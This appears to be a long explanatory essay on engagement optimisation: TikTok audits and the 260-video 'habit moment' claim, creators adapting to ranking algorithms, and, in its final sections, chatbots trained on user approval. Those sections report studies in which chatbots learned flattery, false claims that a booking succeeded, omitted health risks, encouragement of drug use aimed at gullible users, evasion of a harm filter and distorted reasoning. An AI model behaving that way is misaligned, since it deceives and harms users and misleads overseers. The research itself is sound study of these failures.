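| Furniture videos finished in a row | Estimated probability that the viewer is responsive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 89% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 viewers, 50 are responsive, and about 12 of those will finish all four videos. Only one or two of the other 950 will. A viewer who finishes all four is therefore very probably responsive, although about one in nine such viewers is not.

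If the viewer skips the fifth furniture video, the estimate falls from 89% to 75%. Responsive viewers skip 30% of the time, so a typical one finishes seven of ten videos and skips three, which brings the estimate to about 95%.

The example simplifies a real system by assuming that the finishing rates are known and that each video is independent evidence. The second assumption fails if the viewer has fallen asleep. A ranking model also doesn't need a list of topics with a probability for each, since it may represent furniture restoration as a region in its embeddings. But the arithmetic shows how a few minutes of viewing can be enough to identify an interest, and a system that trains as often as ByteDance's Monolith can use the result in the same session.

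### Exploration and exploitation

The system has to show some furniture videos before it can learn anything from them. A viewer it knows nothing about has a 22.5% chance of finishing the first one (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2). If a popular comedy clip has a 40% chance, a system that always showed the video most likely to be finished would show the clip every time and never identify the viewers who finish 70% of furniture videos.

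Exploration means showing a video partly to learn about the user, and exploitation means showing one that the system already expects to succeed. After the user finishes four furniture videos, the system predicts a 64% chance that they will finish the next one. That is now higher than the chance for the comedy clip, so the system can exploit what it has learned by showing another furniture video.

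Vombatkere and colleagues tried to measure how TikTok divides its feed between exploitation and exploration. They used histories that users had requested from TikTok under European data protection law and then donated. The researchers labeled a video as exploitation if it was linked to something the user had already responded to, for example by sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. They labeled everything else as exploration.

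By this measure, slightly more than half of the videos counted as exploitation. But some links arise by chance, because unrelated videos often share a hashtag. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still counted as exploitation. They concluded that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos. The lower figure subtracts all of the chance links.

The range depends on hashtags, a crude guide to content. A ranking model may predict that people who watch furniture restoration will also like pressure washing, but this method would label the first pressure-washing video as exploration. The true share of exploitation could therefore be higher. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok may show so many apparently unrelated videos to learn about its users, or because it has found that variety keeps them coming back.

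They also report that likes and follows drive personalization more than watch time does. That conclusion is weaker, because the labels depend partly on likes and follows. The more videos someone likes, the more likely a later video is to match one of them, so their feed will look more personalized even if TikTok ignores likes.

### Teaching TikTok a topic

Donated histories record only what real people saw. To study how different behavior would have changed the feed, researchers use sock-puppet audits, in which they run scripted accounts and record what the platform shows them.

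In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit on TikTok's mobile app with three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description and hashtags.

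Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the account that watched them and 8.5% for the baseline account. For fitness, the shares were 38% and 1.5%. The difference was largest for sports betting, which made up 89 of 200 videos (44.5%) for the interested account and 3 of 200 (1.5%) for the baseline account, which had shown no interest in it.

These figures don't show how much TikTok can infer from watch time alone, because a search is an explicit signal and 25 searched videos are a strong hint. A separate check in the same paper comes closer to showing this. An account that had never searched for anything watched the cooking videos that happened to appear in its feed, and TikTok then offered it far more cooking videos than it offered accounts with no history.

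Cooking is an easy case, however, because about one video in twelve is about cooking anyway. Sports betting appears in only about one in 67, so the system would need to show an account about 270 videos to collect the four finished videos of the Bayesian example, unless it showed the topic more often or guessed the interest from related videos.

### Turning a topic off

Kaplan and colleagues then tested how well users can get rid of a topic. They needed several accounts with the same history, so they recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok about its viewing and sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated these clones as if they had watched the videos. The researchers copied only the viewing on the For You page, not the searches.

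In a first test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching them and 16% for clones that skipped them. For clones that marked each cooking video "Not Interested", the share was 4.75%, not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The button worked, at least for an account that used it every time. But TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may not know it exists.

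The main experiment repeated this five times for each topic. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

After 200 videos of showing disinterest, some accounts went back to watching the topic while matching accounts continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the account that resumed watching then got significantly more of the topic than its match. Accounts that had been skipping videos relapsed in all five runs for cooking, four for fitness and two for sports betting. Accounts that had used "Not Interested" relapsed in two runs each for cooking and fitness and one for betting.

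The topic came back in these runs because the accounts had started watching it again. This is how the feed should work for someone who has rediscovered cooking, but someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few videos on a bad evening would get the same response. Explicitly rejecting the topic gave more protection than skipping its videos, but did not block it permanently.

Real users are also less consistent than these accounts, which responded to only one topic and always rejected it. A person who skips betting videos will usually watch something else, which gives the system a new interest to exploit. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that people would get the same percentages.

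### Why the audits disagree

Audits of TikTok quickly become outdated. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier studies, including the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. Some of the earlier code was missing or incomplete, and they had to rewrite their own as TikTok changed its website. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterward.

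In 2022, Boeker and Urman reported that following a creator affected the feed most. When Mosnar and colleagues ran similar tests in early 2025, watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account played a video four times. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less alike, with a hashtag similarity of about 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier study.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are simpler explanations. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts and found that the viewing records were almost complete, while most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gaps. If the recommender never received those signals, watching would seem to have a stronger effect than liking or following. The choice of measure also mattered, because a stricter or looser definition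 of similar hashtags could reverse a conclusion.

This is a reason to give more weight to audits of the mobile app, such as the one by Kaplan and colleagues, on how TikTok responds to button presses, and not to treat any percentage as a fixed property of TikTok. In all of these studies, though, viewing affected what the feed showed next.

Inferred interest is only one of the things that determine a feed. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave accounts an interest in flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Each account also watched any cooking videos in its feed. A language model used each video's transcript to decide whether the account should watch, like and bookmark it. The accounts used the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days.

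For each topic, eight accounts began by watching only videos about it. Over the whole period, the politics accounts got 5,117 political videos, which soon made up 60% to 80% of their feeds. The flat-earth accounts got 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of these last three groups, although the accounts had shown no interest in cooking at the start.

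Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics had been used about equally often. TikTok may hold back topics that attract misinformation, but the audit can't establish that from outside. A shortage of suitable new videos could have a similar effect.

The politics accounts on both sides mostly got videos that agreed with them. Four other accounts that watched videos from both sides got more videos opposing the right than supporting it, and the imbalance grew slightly over time. Pecher and colleagues think events in the United States during the audit may explain this. Some earlier audits found a tilt toward the right, so the direction may depend on the news.

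The audit shows that the same behavior can produce very different feeds depending on the topic. It doesn't isolate the effect of watch time, because the accounts also searched, liked and bookmarked.

### The 260-video "habit moment"

The best-known figure for how quickly TikTok hooks users comes from the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), which alleges that TikTok knows "all it takes to hook an average user is viewing 260 videos". The state blacked out this passage, but the redaction was faulty and Kentucky Public Radio recovered the text. A judge then sealed the complaint.

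Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok used the term "habit moment" for the point when a user had watched at least 260 videos in the first week of having an account, and that the figure appeared in presentations about getting more users to stay. The complaint cites an internal TikTok document for the number but does not quote the document there.

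The rest is Kentucky's own reasoning. The state noted that TikTok videos can be as short as eight seconds, multiplied that by 260 and got just under 35 minutes. It concluded that an average user "is likely to become addicted to the platform" in that time. But eight seconds is the length of a very short video, not an average one. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take two hours and ten minutes, or less than 20 minutes a day if the user spreads them over a week.

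A TikTok spokesperson told the Associated Press that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". TikTok denies liability and asked the Scott Circuit Court to dismiss the case. State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit* reports that the court refused. The refusal lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

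Even if TikTok's number is accurate, it doesn't measure addiction. Companies look for early behavior that predicts which newcomers will stay, but that behavior may not be what makes them stay. Suppose newcomers who love short videos watch hundreds in a week and keep the app, while those who find them dull watch a few and delete it. Passing 260 videos would then predict retention very well, even if the 260th video affected viewers no more than the tenth.

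TikTok could test whether early viewing builds a habit by limiting some randomly chosen new users to fewer videos in their first week and checking whether they are less likely than other new users to still be using the app months later. Showing addiction would also require evidence that people have trouble stopping or continue despite harm, since people can use an app every day without being addicted to it.

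The complaint has more relevant evidence than the 260 videos. It cites an internal report in which surveyed TikTok users said they spent too much time in the app. According to the Associated Press, the same internal group called compulsive use "rampant". The complaint also describes a test in which reminders about a time limit reduced teenagers' average use only from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The small drop could mean they couldn't stop, or just that they didn't want to.

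### Interest and susceptibility

A susceptibility is a tendency to respond strongly to a kind of content, whether or not the person would choose it on reflection. Suppose two people each finish 70% of the sports betting videos they see. One is a statistician who enjoys working out the odds, and the other is trying to quit gambling. After four finished videos, the Bayesian estimate that the viewer is "responsive" is 89% for both. "Responsive" in that example covers both interest and susceptibility, and separating them would not improve a model that only has to predict watch time.

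To tell viewers who want a video from those who can't look away, a system would need evidence of what each person wants. A viewer who taps "Not Interested" on betting videos but still watches each one to the end gives a fairly good clue. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did the same, watching each video on the topic in full before rejecting it. TikTok's feed gave more weight to the rejection than to the viewing and showed less of the topic. The conflict between the signals is visible in the data, and a platform could use it either to protect people or to find those who can't look away.

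Several investigators have tested what TikTok shows to accounts that behave like vulnerable people. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts in 2021. According to a summary by Vombatkere and colleagues, lingering on videos about problems such as depression was often enough to fill an account's feed with them.

TikTok's staff ran similar tests. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, report from the unredacted Kentucky complaint that one employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain. Within 20 minutes the employee was in what they called a "negative" filter bubble, a feed that mostly repeats one kind of content. The employee said they had been in a good mood and the videos made them sad. This is one person's account. Following an account is also an explicit signal, so the test shows how fast the feed narrowed but not what TikTok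 could have inferred without such a signal.

The evidence on age is mixed. Pecher and colleagues cite a study that found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok. They also cite their own earlier audit, in which commercial videos, including undisclosed advertising, matched minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal advertising matched adults' interests. The audit's result does not establish that the feed finds minors' weaknesses, since it concerns only their interests.

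People at TikTok knew that the young are more susceptible as a group. In an internal report quoted in the complaint, staff described younger users as "particularly sensitive to reinforcement in the form of social reward" and poor at regulating themselves. The staff were summarizing psychological research, so the report isn't evidence that the ranking model had identified which teenagers were most at risk.

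Together, these findings are good evidence that a feed can concentrate distressing or risky material on an account that watches it, but weak evidence that it detects susceptibility. This is partly because scripted accounts have no moods, gambling problems or wish to stop. When a scripted account lingers on videos about depression, the system receives the same data it would get from a psychology student, so the audit can't show whether the system would treat a depressed viewer differently from the student.

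A better test would use real volunteers, who could complete a standard questionnaire on problem gambling, say which topics they want to avoid, and donate their viewing histories. Researchers could then compare people who had watched similar amounts of betting content up to a given day. If those with a gambling problem got more of it afterward, the system would have detected something beyond the topic, perhaps from when they watched or how often they came back. If both groups got the same amount, the feed would be responding only to what they had watched, though the videos could still do more harm to the people trying to quit.

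## Creators adapting to the ranking algorithm

A ranking model can select only from posts that people have made. Creators who depend on it for their audience change what they make in response to how it ranks posts, so over time the ranking affects which posts get made as well as the order in which they appear.

Creators adapt by repeated trial and error. A creator tries a new title, opening, subject or thumbnail (the still image that advertises a video). The ranking system selects an audience for the post, and a dashboard shows how many people clicked and when they left. The creator then repeats whatever did well, or copies something that did well for someone else.

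### MrBeast's production guide

Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast) is by the numbers the most successful individual creator in YouTube's history. A guide he wrote for his staff leaked in 2024. Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked* dates the guide to about 2022, based on the employees and videos mentioned in it.

In *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, MrBeast tells employees to care about three metrics: the share of people shown a thumbnail who click on it, the average time they watch, and the average percentage of the video they watch. YouTube gives creators a graph showing the exact second when viewers leave. Of the 60 million people who clicked on one of his videos, 21 million left in the first minute, a rate he considers better than other channels'.

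His team plans each video around that graph. They put the most care into the first minute. The next two minutes move quickly through the story, so a video about surviving for weeks in the woods covers several days before minute three. The team places a "re-engagement", usually an expensive spectacle, around minutes three and six to keep viewers who might be getting bored. They put weaker material in the second half, when MrBeast thinks most remaining viewers are in a "lull" and hardly notice that they are watching a video. Endings must be abrupt, because a video that signals its end gives people a reason to leave early. An abrupt ending removes a stopping cue inside the video, much as autoplay removes one between videos.

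The team also used the graphs to redesign advertisements. An old-style sponsor message caused a deep dip in the graph where people skipped it or stopped watching the video. The dip became much smaller when the team wrote sponsors into the story.

Creators see results quickly, because YouTube ranks each upload's early views against those of the creator's previous nine videos. MrBeast also compares two videos of almost identical length. People watched one for 1 minute 38 seconds longer on average, and it got 120 million views to the other's 45 million. He concludes that longer viewing leads to a bigger audience. That is plausible, but a more appealing subject could have increased both viewing time and views.

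Tubefilter's *MrBeast’s leaked production guide is a reminder that YouTube’s top creator does things his own way* (2024) reports that other creators have imitated MrBeast's methods so often that they "feel like sacred tenets". Channels can therefore adopt a technique that one team worked out from its own graphs without doing the analysis themselves.

### Comparison with an evolutionary algorithm

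An evolutionary algorithm solves a problem by generating many candidate solutions, scoring them, and building the next generation from the best. The loop between creators and the ranking algorithm has the same three steps.

| Step | Evolutionary algorithm | Creators on a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random changes to the candidates | New titles, thumbnails, openings and subjects |
| Selection | Survival of the candidates with the highest scores | More viewers, and often more income, for posts that the ranking favors |
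| Inheritance | Copies of the survivors, with further changes | Reuse of one's own successes and imitation of other people's |

There is experimental evidence that creators carry features of rewarded posts into later ones. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes an experiment on Reddit that gave an award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. Recipients posted more, and their new posts were more like their earlier ones. Because the researchers gave the awards at random, recipients were partly repeating work that had been rewarded by chance.

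Creators can predict results, so their variations aren't random. MrBeast could guess, without filming it, that a video of 50 hours in his front yard would get fewer clicks than one of 50 hours in ketchup. Such predictions make the search much faster, but they can be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews studies in which creators made provocative posts or asked viewers for comments because they believed the ranking rewarded this. Some thought that toxic comments helped them. Since creators act on their beliefs about the ranking, some of these tactics may not help them.

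Creators also act on their own tastes. MrBeast tells his staff that the content's goal is "to excite me" and that he will throw away a multimillion-dollar video he dislikes. For one video, his team lowered a house into a field by crane, a choice he admits was arguably illogical given the data. He also dropped a popular series about giving money to streamers after about a dozen videos, although viewers begged for more, because he thinks channels that repeat a format for years always die. A program that only made variations of the highest-scoring videos would have continued the series until its views fell.

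Finally, creators can quit or move to another platform, and the standard they are trying to meet keeps changing as companies adjust their weights and audiences get used to old tricks. The remaining similarity is that a feature can spread because it holds an audience, even if no one set out to exploit whatever makes it work. Selection can spread features even when the ranking model stays fixed. In the simulation *CHASE* (2026), language models rewrote documents over 20 rounds to rank higher under such a model, which changed both the documents and the relationship between rank and quality.

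### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyze what creators will make if they compete for recommendations. Each creator chooses a level of quality, q, and a level of gaming, g. Gaming means tricks that raise engagement but make the content worse for the user, such as a sensational thumbnail or needless outrage. In the simplest version of the model:

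- user's utility = q − g/t + α
- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is how much better or worse effortless content is than doing something else. The cost of a trick relative to quality is γ, which is below 1, so tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement. The platform recommends the content with the highest engagement, but only if the user's utility is at least zero, because otherwise the user leaves. The winning creator earns 1, and every creator pays the cost of their own content:

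creator's payoff = chance of being recommended − q − γg

In equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy. Creators use as many tricks as users will tolerate and provide just enough quality to stop users from leaving, so quality q equals g/t − α, or zero if that is negative, where g is the level of tricks. Creators must choose g at random, because a rival could beat any predictable choice by using slightly more tricks.

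Suppose there are two creators, t is 1 and α is 0. Each unit of gaming then requires a unit of quality, so q = g and the total cost is (1 + γ)g. Each creator picks g at random, with equal probability, between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). A creator who picks g beats the other with probability (1 + γ)g, which is exactly what the content costs. Every choice in the range therefore earns zero on average, and neither creator can do better. The user sees the higher of the two draws, which averages two thirds of the maximum:

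average quality consumed = (2/3) / (1 + γ)

In the model, higher-quality content is also more manipulative, because viewers tolerate tricks such as an absurd title if the video is good enough. MrBeast's combination of extreme titles and very expensive videos fits this pattern. If users differ in tolerance, the correlation holds among posts aimed at the same type of user, but not necessarily across all posts.

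Under the formula, average quality also falls as tricks become more expensive, from 0.67 when they are free to 0.44 when γ is 0.5. If tricks are free, a creator with 0.6 to spend puts all of it into quality, which supports 0.6 of tricks. If γ is 0.5, the creator gets only 0.4 of quality and 0.4 of tricks, because the tricks now cost 0.2. The creator can't save that 0.2 by giving up tricks, because a rival who kept using them would rank higher.

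Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a ranking formula could improve quality, since creators would no longer need to work out how to game it. This would apply to X's release of its weights. But users in their example gain nothing from the extra quality, because gaming rises by the same amount and their utility is zero either way.

Engagement ranking can even be worse for users than random recommendations. This happens with the same two creators and t still at 1, if α is 0.5 and tricks take no effort. Under random recommendations, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so both make effortless content and the user gets 0.5. Under engagement ranking, the average quality consumed rises from 0 to 0.67, but average gaming rises to 1.17, which cancels the content's entire value to the user: 0.67 − 1.17 + 0.5 = 0.

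Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance. If α is zero or negative, both methods leave users with zero benefit. When users' tolerance differs, either method can be better for them, because more tolerant users get some benefit from content mild enough to keep the least tolerant. If tolerance differs widely, engagement ranking can also be bad for the platform. Creators then aim at separate groups and each creator has less to gain from investing, so ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, although a platform can't observe quality directly.

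The model assumes people can tell whether content is worth their time and leave if it isn't. No one in the model ends up worse off than if they had closed the app, so it leaves out the compulsive viewing that critics of feeds worry about most.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted correlation between gaming and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured gaming by the tweet author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are a form of engagement, and anger could attract them without the tweets being any better.

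### Headline tests at Upworthy

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that presented itself as a source of positive news, routinely tested headlines on its visitors. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They chose the most promising, about four on average, and showed them to randomly selected visitors. In one test, 1.10% of the people who saw the best headline clicked on it, compared with 0.66% for the worst.

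*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Click rates for headlines on the same story could differ far more than that, so a headline's success must have depended mostly on something other than the number of negative words.

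Robertson and colleagues found that words expressing sadness increased clicks, words expressing fear reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. They had predicted that all three would increase clicks. Moral language reduced clicks, whereas Brady and colleagues had found that words with both moral and emotional content increased retweets. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they consider their reputation. If so, creators will adapt differently to a platform that ranks by shares than to one that ranks by clicks.

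Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, used the same archive to study headlines that mention group identities. They report that the effects of negativity and identity language add up, so a headline can use both.

Upworthy's editors still used slightly more positive words than negative ones in the headlines they tested, perhaps because of the site's cheerful image. Later stories had lower click rates, which suggests that readers had grown used to the headline style. Meanwhile, Facebook, where Upworthy found much of its audience, changed its policies in response to such headlines.

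### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 change

When Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reshares in 2018, publishers and political parties had to adapt. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes their complaints, drawing on internal company documents.

That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a Facebook official about a post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals were attracting little attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

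Some political parties admitted to Facebook that they had adapted to the change in its ranking algorithm. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

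These accounts are good evidence that people noticed the new incentive and acted on it, but poor evidence of how much the change mattered overall. They rely on insiders' estimates with no comparison group, and blaming Facebook was convenient for those insiders. One figure often cited alongside them is a 43% rise in the proportion of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about political and social debate. It covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which would have made people angrier anyway. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated news on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but acknowledged that this content might have risen regardless of the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman similarly said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

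Some publishers left instead of adapting, so the posts on a platform depend partly on who is willing to keep making them. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change, after years of shifting policies, had convinced them they could no longer rely on Facebook for traffic.

### Randomized changes in reach

Experiments avoid the problem of other events happening at the same time, but most measure how much creators post rather than what they post. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Facebook experiment that showed posts from a randomly chosen 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers got 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a comparison group, but posted only 0.19% more.

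Facebook then trained a model to predict which producers would respond most. When Lada and colleagues divided producers by one of the model's most important features, the more responsive group increased its posting by about 1.5%, compared with 0.11% in the other, though both estimates were imprecise. Facebook built the model into its feed ranking to favor producers who create more when they get attention. The stated aim was to give other users more to enjoy in the future. Mummalaneni and colleagues later proposed a similar formula after their Twitter experiment, but Facebook deployed its version.

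LinkedIn tried moving attention from people who already got plenty of feedback to people who got little. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports that members treated this way were 0.3% more likely to contribute new content, a difference that chance could explain. Such experiments can't show what would happen if a platform boosted everyone. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, raising every post's score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so one creator's extra reach has to come from another's.

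Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, objects more broadly to measuring output this way. He argues that a "post" is not a stable unit like a dollar, so Srinivasan's estimates of how attention affects posting on Reddit could change at any time. That objection is too harsh on a randomized comparison, which still shows what attention did on that site at that time. But it is a good reason not to treat 0.19% as a measure of how far creators adapt, since a party that replaces a policy post with an insult has changed a great deal without posting more often.

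### Audience tastes and audience weaknesses

Adapting to an audience often improves the work. The retention graph that led MrBeast to end videos abruptly also led him to improve his lighting, tell stories faster and use thumbnails that match the video. He warns that if a thumbnail shows a giant yellow bouncy castle among tall buildings and the video shows a smaller red one in a field, viewers will feel lied to and leave. Ranking videos by viewing time therefore discourages this kind of deception, which ranking by clicks alone would reward.

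Platforms can also use attention to encourage creators to make better posts. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the platform recommends only posts above a minimum quality. Some viewers see posts that aren't worth their time, but their attention gives creators a reason to improve, which benefits the viewers who care most about the subject.

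Ranked feeds can also serve unusual tastes, for example by finding viewers for a furniture restorer whose audience would have been too small for television. But the ranking system has to discover those viewers first. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows mathematically that a recommender that explores too little may never learn what a minority of users likes and will show them popular items instead. A creator with a small potential audience may then see poor numbers and wrongly conclude that nobody wants the work.

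The claim that creators and ranking systems search over an audience's tastes means only that they find what people respond to. The claim that they search over its weaknesses is stronger. It requires that some of the winning features exploit the audience instead of satisfying it, and that selection repeatedly favors those features. Occasional disappointments would not support the claim, since every medium produces them.

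Suppose a creator tests two openings for a video and the second keeps 10% more viewers. If the second opening appeals to a taste, its viewers should be at least as glad they watched as viewers of the first. If it exploits a weakness, they should stay longer but value the experience less, or learn less from a video they watched to learn something. The retention graph would show the same gain in both cases, so researchers would have to assign viewers to the openings at random, ask them the next day whether the video was worth their time, and repeat this as creators adapted. If successive winning versions kept gaining viewing time while viewers' later judgments got worse, that would be evidence of a search over weaknesses.

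The Upworthy tests didn't measure how readers felt, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about it. Serra-Garcia's experiment in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (2025) comes closer. She hired 149 freelance writers to summarize scientific articles for the public and offered each a $5 bonus. She randomly assigned each writer's bonus to depend on one of three outcomes: whether a reader could answer questions about the research, chose to read more, or thought the summary would be widely shared.

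The writers paid for clicks or shares included fewer accurate details about the research, but no more false ones. They left out specifics of the methods, said more about why the subject mattered, and used more than twice as many question marks and exclamation points. Readers clicked for more information 25% of the time when the writer was paid for clicks and 20% when the writer was paid to inform. Readers who clicked learned more, but among those shown only the summaries, readers of the ones written for clicks or shares scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research. Readers of the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research only suggested.

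The experiment shows that paying for attention can lead to writing that attracts more readers but informs them less. The extra clicks kept the overall loss of knowledge small, and some readers may have preferred a livelier summary to a more informative one. The writers had no dashboard and could not revise their work in response to results. They relied on what they already knew about attracting readers, so the experiment can't show whether repeated feedback would have widened the gap between clicks and knowledge.

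## Systems that generate what they are rewarded for

The language model behind a chatbot writes its own output, whereas a ranking model depends on creators for its posts. If a company trains the language model on its users' approval, nobody has to think of each variation, and over many rounds of training the output can move toward things no person has written.

### From selecting replies to learning them

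Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial companions, took an intermediate step by ranking replies that a chatbot generates. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. The chatbot drafts several replies to each message, a second model scores them by how likely the user is to keep chatting, and the app sends the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

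Training goes further because it changes the chatbot itself. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes replies to a user's message.
2. The user reacts, for example with a thumbs-up, a heart or another message.
3. The company turns the reaction into a reward, often through a second model that has learned to predict reactions.
4. An update adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded replies more likely, and the loop starts again.

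An invented example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 5% of a model's replies flatter the user, and flattery always gets the highest reward. If the system picks the highest-reward reply out of four, it will pick a flattering one 19% of the time. If training then teaches the model to write replies like the ones picked, 19% of its drafts will be flattering, and the same selection will pick a flattering reply 56% of the time. After a third round, the figure is 96%. Real training is less efficient, but a rare behavior can become the usual one in a few rounds.

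Meta tried training on approval with real users, who gave a heart to about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot on this prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared them on at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts than a version trained without the prediction, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

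The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it also said goodbye more often, sometimes for no reason. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model could not distinguish farewells that prompted a heart from farewells that merely coincided with one. Training on this proxy led to some strange replies. In one sample, a user greets the chatbot and it answers, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you."

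The live test confirms that training on approval gets more approval from real people, especially in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It doesn't show how many of the extra hearts came from the warmer tone and how many from the farewells. The farewells were a flaw, but they at least gave people a reason to leave, and training on conversation length would have discouraged that.

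### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more dangerous kind of approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and updated it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In most of the settings, the highest ratings went to behavior that the original safety training discouraged:

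- Users asking for support with a problem such as drug use approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so.
- Users booking a trip disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- Users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
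- Users asking political questions approved of agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree with extreme views.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. A model can be expected to learn to give bad advice if every user rewards it, so Williams and colleagues also ran the support setting with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

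Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100% by giving each group the response it approves of. Training on approval favors this targeting even though it adds only two percentage points.

The chatbot could distinguish users who rewarded encouragement from the others because their background descriptions differed. Those who rewarded it came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention these traits. Audits of TikTok have been unable to establish this kind of detection. A chatbot may also have more information about its users than a video feed does, since people describe their problems to it.

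The usual safeguards did not work well. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only a little. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before each update stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the changes, and missed them completely when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice.

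Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A language model, unlike a ranking model, can give an explanation of what it does, but training may distort that explanation to fit whatever earned the reward.

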